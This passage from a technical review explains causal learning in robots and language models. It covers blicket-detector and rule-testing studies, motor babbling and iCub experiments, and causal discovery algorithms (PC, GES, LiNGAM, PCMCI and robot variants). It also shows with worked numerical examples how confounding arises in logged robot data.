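| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
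| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Active adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

Every model did worse with the AND rule, as the adults did. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study of language-model agents that found the same preference for OR rules. GPT-5 still succeeded more often than the average adult under both rules, and stronger models than any of these six now exist. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models stayed below the top human performers under the AND rule, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 attempts covered only six arrangements of objects, each repeated four times, so small differences between models mean little.

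Choosing one's own tests doesn't help much if the tests can only confirm a guess. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would be told that they fit, even though the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

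Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found the same habit in 11 language models. Instructions to consider counterexamples raised the models' average success from 42% to 56%. Models that the researchers then trained to test this way also did better on the blicket task. A later section covers how much robots can rely on language models for causal knowledge.

### Robots that learn by moving

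The simplest experiment a robot can run is on its own body. Babies move their fingers, hands and wrists at random, and these movements develop into deliberate reaching and grasping at four to five months. In the robot version, called **motor babbling**, the robot tries random joint positions, records what its cameras or touch sensors detect, and learns which commands produce which movements. Because the commands are random, there is no confounder between them and the movements.

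Hellström reports that roboticists have explored motor babbling fairly well. In one study, a robot learned the causal relations between moving its arm, touching an object and seeing the object move, and used them to tell real objects from visual artefacts. Motor babbling becomes slow when a robot has many joints. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million possible postures, so engineers need some way of choosing which to try.

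What a robot learns by acting can be as narrow as what a baby learns. Goddu and Gopnik describe experiments in which a ribbon connects a baby's foot to a hanging mobile. Three-month-olds quickly learn which kicks make the mobile move, but if the experimenter ties the ribbon to the other foot, they have to learn again.

Learning about objects takes more than babbling. In a study that Hellström reviews, a two-armed Baxter robot watched a person push a block with a hoe. A causal discovery algorithm drew a provisional causal graph from those demonstrations but could not determine the direction of every arrow. To decide the remaining directions, the robot set one variable itself and compared the results. The students in the rocket task were supposed to use their tests in roughly the same way.

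The closest robot counterpart to a child with a blicket detector may be the humanoid iCub with a tank of water. In *Humanoid infers Archimedes' principle* (Bhat, Mohan and colleagues, 2016), iCub dropped objects into water and learned what makes the level rise. An object that sinks displaces its own volume of water, and one that floats displaces its own weight in water. Before each action, the robot recalled similar past episodes and predicted the result. It then compared the prediction with what happened and adjusted its beliefs about which properties matter. It learned, for example, that an object's colour doesn't affect how much water it displaces.

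After handling only a few objects, the robot made predictions for new ones that came close to the physical law. Bhat and colleagues report that this did not depend on which objects it had explored or in what order. This is an advance on motor babbling, because what the robot learned also held for objects it had never touched. Its exploration was still far more limited than a child's, since it worked on a single effect and could discover that size matters only if it could already represent size. A later version of the task, in *Causal Learning by a Robot with Semantic-Episodic Memory in an Aesop's Fable* (2020), is based on the story of the thirsty crow that drops pebbles into a pitcher to raise the water. iCub has a jar of water and a set of objects within reach, and the paper models how memory for facts and memory for events could together support causal learning.

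### Rewarding good experiments

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, so the reward largely determines what they find out. Kosoy and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for lighting up a blicket detector should put every object on it. This works under both rules, so it doesn't show which one applies. Many researchers add a bonus for reaching new or surprising situations, but the bonus isn't tied to any causal question.

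Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, instead rewarded agents for correctly naming the blickets in a quiz after exploring. With up to 3 million steps of training, the agents did well on the arrangements they had trained on and poorly on ones held back from training. They could quickly tell an AND machine from an OR machine, but could not tell which objects were blickets. There are only a handful of possible arrangements, so the training may have been too limited for them to learn anything more general.

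Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Curiosity*, reward the experiment itself. Suppose a robot pushes a block and it doesn't move. The block may be heavy or the floor may be rough, and pushing harder won't show which. Lifting the block would, because friction with the floor makes no difference to lifting. Their reward favours actions whose results depend on one hidden property. It works like this:

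1. A planner picks a sequence of movements and tries it on many simulated blocks that differ in several hidden ways.
2. The reward is high if the results fall neatly into two groups, such as "rose" and "stayed down". Formally, it is high when a model with two groups needs little extra information to describe what happened.
3. The planner shifts towards the sequences that scored best and tries again.
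4. Each block gets a label according to its group, which in this case amounts to light or heavy.
5. The search starts again within each group, to find an experiment for another property.

In the last step, the agent can't hold a block's weight constant, as a scientist would, but it can choose to use only blocks it believes are equally heavy. The agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight, though no one had told them that weight mattered. Conventional planners trained with supervision needed about 2.5 times as much data. The agents could also adapt the lifting movement to other tasks, such as pushing.

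The reward doesn't guarantee that the outcome depends on only one property. Suppose a block slides only if it is light and the floor is smooth. Pushing then separates the blocks that move from those that don't, but these groups mix up weight and friction. This is the AND rule again, and an agent that trusted the groups would make the same mistake as the adults. Sontakke and colleagues also assume that the hidden properties are independent and stay fixed while the agent works, and they could reset every block after each attempt, which a robot in a kitchen usually can't do. A later section covers the formal theory of which experiments identify a whole causal graph.

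### Which human abilities robots share

In *Tracking the evolution of causal cognition in humans*, Lombard and Gärdenfors (2017) propose seven grades of causal understanding. The lowest is a baby connecting its own kick to the movement of its foot, and the highest is applying causal knowledge from one area to another. Hellström used these grades as a starting point for eight categories of causal ability in robots. The table shows the two lists side by side.

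| What the robot works out | Closest human grade | Work on robots |
|---|---|---|
| How its commands move its body | 1: linking one's own movement to its effect | Motor babbling |
| How its movements change the world | Arguably part of grade 1 | Baxter and the hoe |
| How things in the world affect each other | 6: causes between lifeless things, as when wind brings down an apple | iCub and the water |
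| What lies behind a movement it sees someone make | 2: linking another person's action to its effect | Copies of mirror neurons, which respond both to one's own actions and to other people's |
| What a person in view wants or intends | 3 and 5: reading the minds of people and of animals | A large literature on recognising intentions |
| What someone did earlier, from the traces | 4: inferring that somebody passed, from tracks in the snow | A few systems that infer unseen actions |
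| Which actions will reach its goal | Arguably part of grade 7 | Task planners, with effects that engineers write in or the robot learns |
| New solutions, including what would have happened otherwise | 7: carrying causal knowledge to a new area, as from falling apples to other things wind could move | Very little |

Hellström found some robot work in all eight categories, but only one category, recognising what people intend, had many papers. Even there, most systems rely on correlations. A care robot that sees someone take juice from the fridge might conclude that the person is thirsty, even if they are pouring a glass for a guest or throwing the bottle away.

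Robots gained these abilities in a different order from humans. In Lombard and Gärdenfors's scheme, understanding how lifeless things affect each other comes late, after reading other minds. A robot can study falling objects or rising water before it can recognise any intention, because physical effects are easy to repeat and measure. Hellström therefore doesn't treat the abilities as successive stages for robots.

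The biggest gap is in the last row. After a few demonstrations, the four-year-olds in Lucas and colleagues' study carried the AND rule from one set of objects to the next, which is a modest form of this ability. But the 2022 reinforcement-learning agents mostly failed on new arrangements. Hellström describes only one robot study in this category that used counterfactuals, and it changed recorded scenes in simulation to find versions the robot's controller could handle.

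Hellström suggests that such gaps arise partly because the causes that matter for a robot's work are often things like a person's intentions or emotions, while its sensors measure distances and echoes. The review dates from 2021, before the first vision-language-action models, and robots can now recognise far more in a camera image. But recognising a wet floor is still not enough for a robot to predict how the floor will affect its wheels.

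## Finding causes in recorded robot data

Experiments take up a robot's time and can break things, while logging its ordinary work takes almost no extra effort. Several kinds of causal discovery algorithms can work from such logs.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The simplest useful case has three variables. The outer two, X and Y, each have a direct link to the middle one, Z, but not to each other. A delivery robot's motor provides an example of each possible arrangement, with the motor's current as Z:

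- In a **chain**, X → Z → Y, a heavy load makes the motor draw more current, and the current heats the motor.
- In a **fork**, X ← Z → Y, the current makes the battery voltage sag and also heats the motor.
- In a **collider**, X → Z ← Y, a heavy load and a steep slope each increase the current.

The table gives invented correlations for the three graphs. The last column is the partial correlation, which measures how strongly X and Y are still related among moments when Z has the same value.

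| Graph | X and Z | Z and Y | X and Y | X and Y, given Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fork | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Collider | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.56 |

For linear relations, the formula for the last column is

r(X, Y | Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ r_ZY) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_ZY²)).

In the chain and the fork, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. In the collider it is 0 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36, and dividing by 0.64 gives −0.56.

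The chain and the fork match in every column, so we can't use these numbers to tell them apart, however long the log is. The collider has the opposite pattern, in which load and slope are unrelated overall but become related once the current is known. If the current is high and the floor is level, the load is probably heavy.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It needs a table of observations and a rule for deciding when two variables count as independent. Castri, Mghames and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Causal Discovery from Robot Sensor Data in Dynamic Scenarios*, set out its steps. Here they are for a robot that logs load, slope, current and motor temperature:

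1. Link every variable to every other, which gives six links.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. Load and slope lose theirs.
3. Delete the link between any two that become independent given a third variable, then given two others, and so on. Load and temperature lose their link because they are independent given the current, and so do slope and temperature.
4. Look for colliders. Load and slope both link to the current but not to each other, and they were independent without taking the current into account. Only a collider does this, so both arrows point to the current.
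5. Work out other directions from these. If temperature affected the current, load and temperature would form a collider too and would be independent without the current. They weren't, so the arrow runs from current to temperature.

In this case the algorithm finds every arrow without an experiment. Usually it leaves some links without a direction, and the output represents a Markov equivalence class. For the corridor log from the first section, it would return three links without arrowheads.

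PC assumes that the rows are separate draws from one unchanging system, that the graph has no loops, and that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. It also assumes faithfulness. Pearl calls a closely related assumption stability, because an independence that comes from the graph persists when the strengths of the effects change. Li's (2022) review, *Deep Causal Learning for Robotic Intelligence*, defines stability as an unrelated property, that of probability distributions whose sums keep the same shape.

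The time PC takes depends on how many links the true graph has. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, and each pair has 262,144 possible sets of other variables to test it against. PC tests each pair only against sets of its current neighbours and stops once it deletes the link, so it is fast when each variable has few neighbours.

### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods take the same table but rate entire graphs by how well they fit. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

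score = log P(data | graph, best-fitting parameters) − (k / 2) log n

Here k is the number of parameters and n the number of rows. An extra arrow always improves the fit a little, so the second term penalizes it. With 1,000 rows, the penalty for each arrow in a linear graph is 3.45 points, so adding an arrow raises the score only if the partial correlation it accounts for is above about 0.08. A chain and a fork fit equally well with the same number of parameters, so they get the same score, and the output is again an equivalence class.

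The difficulty is the number of possible graphs. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, five allow 29,281 and ten allow more than four billion billion. Greedy equivalence search (GES) avoids listing them all by starting with no arrows, repeatedly adding the one that raises the score most, and then removing arrows where that raises the score further. Li notes that scoring relaxes the faithfulness assumption, but the standard proof that GES finds the right equivalence class, given enough data, still assumes faithfulness and no hidden causes.

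### Using the shape of the noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can distinguish a chain from a fork. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise, that the noise doesn't follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, and that there are no loops or hidden common causes.

Suppose a motor setting X switches at random between −1 and 1, and the wheel speed Y equals X plus a disturbance that is also −1 or 1 with equal chance. The best line for predicting Y from X is Y = X, and its error is the disturbance, which is independent of X. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0, so the size of the error depends on Y. If speed caused the setting, this error would be independent of Y, so the setting must cause the speed. If the setting and disturbance had both been Gaussian, the error would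 have looked independent in both directions.

With more variables, LiNGAM models the system as x = Ax + μ, where A holds the strength of every arrow and μ is the noise. It then looks for an order of the variables in which each one depends only on those before it, and returns a single graph with the strength of each arrow. LiNGAM doesn't require faithfulness, and its running time grows with roughly the third or fourth power of the number of variables, far more slowly than the number of graphs. Its main weakness for robots is that contact, friction and rotating joints produce nonlinear relations.

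### Data that arrive as a time series

When a robot's sensor takes ten readings a second, each reading is usually close to the last. The readings are therefore not independent samples, and this can make unrelated variables look related.

Suppose two unrelated signals each keep 95% of their deviation from average from one reading to the next. Two minutes of data gives 1,200 readings, but these provide only as much information about the signals' correlation as about 61 independent readings would. A standard test that treats all 1,200 as independent would find a statistically significant correlation about two times in three, although its threshold is meant to allow one false alarm in 20.

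Jakob Runge's PCMCI method works in two stages. It takes several time series, a test of independence and the longest delay to consider between a cause and its effect.

1. A version of PC looks through the past values of all variables, including each variable's own past, and makes a shortlist of likely direct causes for each one.
2. The momentary conditional independence test takes each possible cause, say X one step ago and Y now. It checks whether they are related once the other shortlisted causes of Y and the shortlisted causes of X are known.

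Because each variable's own past is normally on its shortlist, the second stage compares what was new in X with what is new in Y. The method produces a graph in which each arrow has a delay and a strength, and points from the earlier variable to the later one. *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025) explains that the original method covers only delayed effects, while PCMCI+ also covers those that happen within one sampling interval.

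PCMCI assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes and relations that stay the same throughout the recording. The number of links to test grows in proportion to the longest delay and to the square of the number of variables. Eight variables give 64 possible links with delays of up to one step and 640 with delays of up to ten.

### Hidden causes and brief contact

Robots are often affected by causes they don't record. In *Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones*, Cannizzaro, Howard and colleagues (2023) describe a drone that surveys a salt mine. Ventilation wind pushes the drone around, and salt dust affects its motors and sensors. The wind can change quickly and at random, so a causal graph that fits one minute's data may not fit the next. The researchers also cite an evaluation on road drivers in which discovery methods reported many false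 causal links, which they attribute to changing conditions and limited data.

A related problem is that a gripper moves a cup only while touching it. If it touches the cup for 2% of a recording, the correlation between their velocities over the whole recording is about 0.14, even though they move together perfectly during contact. PCMCI returns one graph for the whole recording, so an arrow from gripper to cup would be wrong 98% of the time, and a missing arrow would be wrong during contact, when it matters. If the recording contains no contact, no test can find the arrow.

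One solution is to record contact as a variable. The arrows from contact and gripper velocity to cup velocity then hold all the time, and the rule for cup velocity specifies that the gripper's motion affects the cup only during contact. This works only if the test can detect such a rule, and a linear test may not.

### When a controller hides a cause

Feedback control can make a strong cause almost invisible. A cruise controller opens the throttle on hills so that the vehicle's speed stays constant. Let H be the steepness of the road, T the throttle and S the speed, each measured as a deviation from its average and in units that make the effects equal:

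S = T − H + N

N stands for small disturbances such as gusts of wind. On any given slope, raising the throttle by 1 raises the speed by 1. But a perfect controller sets T = H, and so

S = H − H + N = N.

The speed now depends only on the gusts. Neither throttle nor slope is correlated with speed, even though throttle drives speed.

This violates faithfulness. PC would delete the throttle–speed and slope–speed links in its first round, leaving a graph in which nothing in the log affects the speed. Taking the slope into account doesn't help, because the throttle never varies on a given slope. A planner that used this graph would predict that closing the throttle on a hill has no effect on the speed.

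Data from an imperfect controller can be just as misleading. Suppose the controller offsets 99% of the slope's effect on speed, and the effect of gusts varies a tenth as much as the slope's. The correlation between throttle and speed is then about −0.1. More throttle goes with slightly lower speed because steep hills cause both.

Robots are full of controllers that hold a speed, a joint angle or a grip force steady, and engineers design them to make effects cancel. The usual defence of faithfulness, that effects rarely cancel exactly by chance, therefore doesn't cover them. The better a controller works, the harder it is to detect these effects in its log. A real cruise controller usually reacts to errors in the speed rather than to the slope itself, so a recording sampled fast enough does contain small traces of the loop, though noise may hide them.

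Engineers can make the throttle's effect on speed visible by adding a small random signal to the throttle. If the signal varies a fifth as much as the slope, the correlation between throttle and speed on a given slope rises from zero to 0.89, but the speed varies a little over twice as much as before. Because the signal partly sets the throttle from outside, the data are no longer passively recorded.

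### Versions built for robots

Most work on causal discovery from robot sensor data starts from PCMCI. Filtered PCMCI (F-PCMCI), from Castri, Mghames and colleagues, is meant to be faster because it first removes variables that don't matter. The filter uses transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each variable, it adds the most informative source, then the next, until none adds a significant amount of information. It discards any variable with no links, and PCMCI checks the rest.

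The first test of F-PCMCI used simulated brain recordings with five variables and 5,000 samples, for which the true causal graph was known. PCMCI's graph differed from the true one in 8 links, and F-PCMCI's in 4. F-PCMCI also reduced the run time from 91 minutes to 39.

Castri and colleagues then used THÖR, a set of recordings of people walking and carrying packages in a mock warehouse. For each walker they computed eight variables, such as speed, distance to the goal and risk of collision. PCMCI took almost 80 minutes to find a causal graph and F-PCMCI took under 18. Nobody knows the true graph for human walkers, so they gave the graphs to a neural network that forecast the next 4.8 seconds of movement. Its average error was 0.40 standard deviations without a graph, 0.37 with PCMCI's and 0.36 with F-PCMCI's. This is weak evidence that the arrows are right, because variables that accompany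 a movement without causing it can also improve a forecast.

Like the gripper and the cup, people affect each other only when close, and the formula for collision risk accounts for this with a switch at 1.5 metres. But the formula also contains the walker's speed, so a causal arrow from speed to risk comes partly from how risk is calculated and would appear whatever people did.

ROS-Causal runs PCMCI or F-PCMCI on the robot while the robot is still collecting data. It works within ROS, the software framework that most research robots use. Castri, Beraldo and colleagues tested it in *Experimental Evaluation of ROS-Causal in Real-World Human-Robot Spatial Interaction Scenarios* (2024). They asked 15 people to walk between four goals in a small room while a wheeled TIAGo robot crossed their paths. The robot tracked each person with a laser scanner ten times a second for about five minutes. The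 variables in the analysis were the person's speed, distance to the goal and risk of collision.

With 90 to 210 seconds of data, ROS-Causal produced the expected graph, in which goal distance and risk each affect speed and are affected by it. Two minutes of data gave the best compromise, and analysing them took about 100 seconds. This is fast enough for a robot to update a graph every few minutes but not to react to someone in the doorway. F-PCMCI was no faster than PCMCI here, because the data required a slower way of estimating transfer entropy.

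Castri and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each graph with the one that ROS-Causal had found in simulation, which had matched their expectations. Recordings longer than 210 seconds gave worse graphs, which they attribute to overfitting in the independence test. An engineer who didn't already know the right graph would have had no way to choose the best length.

A robot's onboard memory is also limited. *From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics* (Castri, Mghames and Bellotto, 2023) proposes that the robot relearn its causal graph every few minutes and discard the old data. When the old and new graphs differ, the robot would keep the links with the strongest statistical evidence. The paper includes no experiments, and this rule could let false links build up. If a link that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of being detected in each round, it has a 64% chance of being detected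 at least once in 20 rounds.

CAnDOIT, from the same group in 2024, adds a small amount of data from interventions. It builds on a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes. For each variable that someone sets from outside, it adds an artificial variable to the graph with an arrow into the one they set. This lets it analyse ordinary and experimental data together without confusing them.

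In tests on random simulated systems with 5 to 12 variables, CAnDOIT received 1,000 ordinary samples and 300 from interventions, while the older method received 1,300 ordinary ones. CAnDOIT left fewer links without a clear direction and had higher overall accuracy, though it ran more slowly. In nonlinear systems, the two methods produced about the same number of wrong links. A second intervention improved the results, but a third didn't, probably because each intervention then had only 100 samples.

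In the robot test, which was also simulated, a camera on a robot finger recorded the brightness of a cube and of the floor, both of which depended on the camera's height. When the height was left out of the data, the older method found that the two brightnesses were related but could not determine why. The experimenters then turned the floor green, so that its brightness no longer depended on the height. CAnDOIT correctly detected a hidden common cause from 475 ordinary samples and 125 samples with the green floor.

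Another PCMCI variant supplied the graph for the 2026 navigation system by Castri and colleagues, which a later section covers.

### Tests on machines with known causes

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need data from a system whose causes they already know. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the standard test cases. Several of the best known are purely simulated, such as an 8-variable model of lung disease and a 37-variable model of intensive care.

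Simulated data can make causal discovery too easy. In a chain of three variables where each equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A program that sorted the variables by variance would find the right order, but it would fail if the first variable were recorded in millimetres instead of metres. According to CERTAIN, the research centre where Jonas Wahl works, Wahl and Christopher Lohse looked for this pattern in time series from climate, rivers and laboratory devices, and found it in some real datasets but not in others.

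The laboratory devices are the **causal chambers**, which Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built at ETH Zürich and described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). One is a small wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers, and the other is a light tunnel with a lamp, rotating polarisers and light sensors. A computer can set most of the 32 variables in the wind tunnel and of the 41 in the light tunnel. The true causal graph comes from known physics and randomised experiments. The wind tunnel also has a mode that works like the cruise controller, constantly adjusting the fans to keep the air pressure steady.

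Gamella and colleagues ran three discovery methods. On the light tunnel, GES used ordinary data, and UT-IGSP used data from interventions. Both found the strong, linear effects of the lamp on the sensors but had trouble with weak effects and with the polarisers. The amount of light that passes through two polarisers depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them. If that angle varies evenly from −90° to 90°, its correlation with brightness is exactly zero, even though the angle affects the brightness.

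On time series from the wind tunnel, PCMCI+ missed most of the true arrows and did about as well as random guessing, even though the data matched the settings it is meant for. This was one test with one set of choices, on a chamber rather than a robot. But a wind tunnel with known physics is a simpler system than a room full of people, so PCMCI's success with three variables in the ROS-Causal experiment is weak evidence of how it would do with thirty.

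More recent methods train a neural network on many simulated systems and apply it to new data. *CDFM* (2026) tested one such method on data from the chambers. It scored 0.83 and 0.52 on two measures of accuracy, compared with 0.76 and 0.45 for the best rival on each. The second of these rivals was PC, a method from the early 1990s. Scores varied by ±0.1 to 0.2, more than the gaps between the methods.

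Hidden causes remain a problem even with a good physical model to test against. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) used the light tunnel for a narrower task, finding which variable an outside change had acted on. When that variable was in the data, a method called RCG identified it in all 52 cases. When it was hidden, the methods had to identify every variable it directly affected. RCG's score fell to 50%, and a second method, RCD, fell from 90% to 69%. The paper's own method, RCA-DCM, allows for hidden causes and scored 88% with the variable in the data and 87% with it hidden. However, it scored only 63% on cases where it had to identify several variables.

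## When a robot's own action counts as an experiment

When a robot chose the actions in its own log, its engineers know what information each choice depended on. If the log contains all of that information, they can use it to predict the effects of the robot's actions without finding the causal graph or assuming faithfulness. Discovery algorithms instead treat the log as a record of events that nobody controlled.

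### The result and its proof

Let h be the robot's recorded history, meaning every observation and action up to now. Let a be the action it takes next and s′ the state that follows. Let u stand for everything that affects the result but is missing from the log, such as the weight of a box. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a design for a robot world model, prove that

p(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | h, do(a))

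as long as the acting policy chose a from h alone, apart from any random choice of its own. A model learns the left side by predicting what came next in the log. The right side is the effect of acting. The proof compares how each side averages over u:

1. If someone sets the action from outside, it carries no information about u, so p(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ_u p(s′ | h, u, a) p(u | h).
2. In a log, the action might carry such information, so p(s′ | h, a) = Σ_u p(s′ | h, u, a) p(u | h, a).
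3. The policy knew nothing about u beyond what h contains. For anyone who already knows h, seeing a adds nothing, so p(u | h, a) = p(u | h) and the two sums are equal.

This is the adjustment formula again, with the whole history in place of the obstacles. A randomised trial is the special case in which the policy does not depend on h either. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats reinforcement learning as already causal, since its standard problems are special cases of causal models.

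### Why limited senses are not enough to cause confounding

The proof does not limit how much u contains. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a door that has two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green.

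Suppose the log comes from a colour-blind person. Button A opens the door on 60% of presses and button B on 40%, and those are the right predictions for any colour-blind person who decides to press one. Not seeing the light makes the predictions less certain but doesn't bias them. Now suppose the log comes from someone who sees the light and always presses the right button. Every press opens the door, so a colour-blind learner would conclude that both buttons always work. Hidden information causes confounding only if it affects the choice of action as well as the result.

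A robot can still learn the wrong effects of its actions from its own data if its model leaves out part of h. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows that observations act as confounders when the policy used them but the model ignores them. Suppose a policy closes the gripper only when the camera shows a cup between the fingers. A model that predicts from only the first image and the list of commands will find that closing the gripper nearly always leaves the robot holding a cup. A planner that relies on this model may close the gripper when no cup is there.

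Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, compared simulated trips with and without a signal, 100 in all. When the gap ahead looked too narrow, the robot flashed a light 65% of the time to ask people to step aside. It reached its goal on 63% of the trips with a signal and 84% of those without, so signalling seemed to lower the success rate by 21 percentage points. But suitcases in the corridor both prompted signals and blocked the way. Adjusting for them changed the estimate to a 6-point gain. Most of that gain comes from the trips with suitcases, where 5 of 19 succeeded with a signal and 1 of 10 without. Chance could easily produce that difference.

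### A demonstrator who feels what the log omits

Much robot data comes from people, who sense things that the robot can't. Suppose an operator lifts boxes by remote control, wearing a glove that passes on how each box feels. Half of the boxes are slippery. The operator grips hard on 90% of the slippery boxes but on only 10% of the dry ones, because a hard grip can dent the cardboard. The log records the grip and whether the box fell, but not whether it was slippery. With invented drop rates, 2,000 lifts would come out on average like this:

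| Lift | Number | Drops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery box, hard grip | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Slippery box, soft grip | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Dry box, hard grip | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Dry box, soft grip | 900 | 45 | 5% |

An engineer who has only the log can't separate slippery boxes from dry ones. They would see 272 drops in 1,000 hard grips (27%) and 105 in 1,000 soft grips (10.5%), and might tell the robot to grip softly. Yet a hard grip is safer for both kinds of box. Forcing one grip on every box would give:

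- do(hard): 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16
- do(soft): 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

The third step of the proof fails here. Nothing in the log before the lift shows whether a box is slippery, so there is a 50% chance that it is. If the log then shows a hard grip, that chance rises to 90%, because the operator felt the box before choosing the grip. With a million more demonstrations, the estimates would become more precise but would still be wrong.

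If the robot lifts the boxes itself and chooses its grip by tossing a coin, its choice no longer depends on which boxes are slippery, even though it still can't feel the difference. Of 2,000 lifts, about 500 would fall into each row of the table. In 1,000 hard-grip lifts, the robot would drop 150 slippery boxes and 10 dry ones, or 16%. In 1,000 soft-grip lifts, it would drop 300 slippery boxes and 25 dry ones, or 32.5%. These are the correct drop rates for the two grips. A few hundred lifts would usually be enough to choose between them. With 100 lifts per grip, the measured difference would fall within about 12 points of the true 16.5 in 95% of such experiments.

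Gasse and colleagues describe a more dangerous version. Human drivers brake when they notice someone about to cross the road, before that person steps into the view of the car's camera. A model trained on the camera's recordings could wrongly learn that braking makes people appear in front of the car, and that it can avoid hitting anyone by never braking.

Operators of real robots also use information that the log lacks. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer manipulation team gives the example of an operator who closes the gripper on the basis of a side view while the data contain only a blocked front view. They then ran a test in which a robot had to pick up a block with its nearer hand, but the block lay outside its first camera image. They trained a policy on each of three kinds of demonstration and gave each policy 30 trials:

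| What the operator did | Policy chose the right hand | Policy moved the block successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Used the robot's cameras, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Leaned the robot over to look, then chose a hand | 100% | 60% |

Limiting the operator to the robot's cameras made almost no difference when the operator still knew the answer from another source. The policy chose correctly only when the recording included that information before the choice.

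Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, found that restricting the operator's view was enough on its own to improve the policies learned by small wheeled robots pushing boxes into a hole in the floor. Policies did substantially better when the operator had seen only the robot's camera stream than when the operator had watched the whole floor, even though a restricted view can lead to less efficient driving. Both studies measured how well policies copied people, not how well models predicted the effects of actions, but a missing cue can harm both copying and prediction.

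### Commands, movements and side effects

The result also assumes that an action in the log is the same as the action the robot will take later. But robots don't move exactly as commanded. In *HWAM* (2026), the average gap between the commanded joint angle and the angle measured afterwards is 4.4 degrees on a mobile humanoid and 0.65 degrees on a stationary two-armed robot.

Only the command fits the proof, because the policy chose it from h, while the movement also depends on u. Suppose a robot pushes boxes and the heavy ones slow its arm down. If the log lists the arm's measured speed as the action, slow pushes will coincide with heavy boxes, and a model will learn that pushing slowly makes boxes stop short. This is the same error as with the grip, and choosing the commands at random would not remove it.

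Commands can also contain information that movements lack. When a plug meets its socket, the hand almost stops, but the operator keeps commanding it forward, and this presses the plug in. *Beyond State-as-Action* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on the same demonstrations to copy either the recorded commands or the measured movements. The policy that copied commands fully inserted a cable in 21 of 35 trials, compared with 9 of 35 for the one that copied movements. For a second connector, the figures were 10 of 30 and 0 of 30. For moving a package, where little resisted the arm, both policies succeeded in 24 of 30 trials.

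Logs therefore need to record both the commanded and the measured motion. The *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) dataset includes commanded and measured positions and velocities for each motor of a mobile robot, as well as its torque. Even then, the same recorded number can refer to different physical actions, because a calibration error changes which posture a joint reading corresponds to. In the Maniformer tests, a policy failed all 30 trials on a robot with such an error. The team also found that some filters for smoothing motion take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but delay certain movements by more than 200 milliseconds. In a log with ten rows a second, the effect of a command would then appear at least two rows late.

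Actions also come with other changes. An operator who worries that a box is slippery probably lifts it more slowly as well as gripping it harder. If the log records only the grip, the lifts recorded as hard grips were also slow, and a robot that grips hard at normal speed is doing something different. Baldo and colleagues' robot waited about five seconds after each signal so that people could move, but didn't wait when it gave no signal. The estimated gain of 6 points is therefore the combined effect of signalling and waiting. Separating the two would require trips on which the robot waited without signalling.

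### Actions that nobody tried

The equality holds only for actions that the policy sometimes took in the situation in question. The cruise controller from the previous section is an extreme case, because recording the slope would remove the confounding from its log but still leave only one throttle setting for each slope. Baldo and colleagues' robot never signalled in a clear corridor, and they suggest giving it a small probability of doing so.

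Robot datasets have a large gap of this kind because they consist mostly of successful demonstrations. According to *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026), when contact with an object fails, existing robot world models barely do better than predicting no change in the image.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to fix this by adding the missing actions to the training data. They altered successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then ran the altered versions and trained existing models further on the results. On 484 simulated failures, a model with extra training on ordinary data predicted success for 80%, while four models also trained on the altered actions did so for 30% to 43%. On a physical arm moving a cup, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

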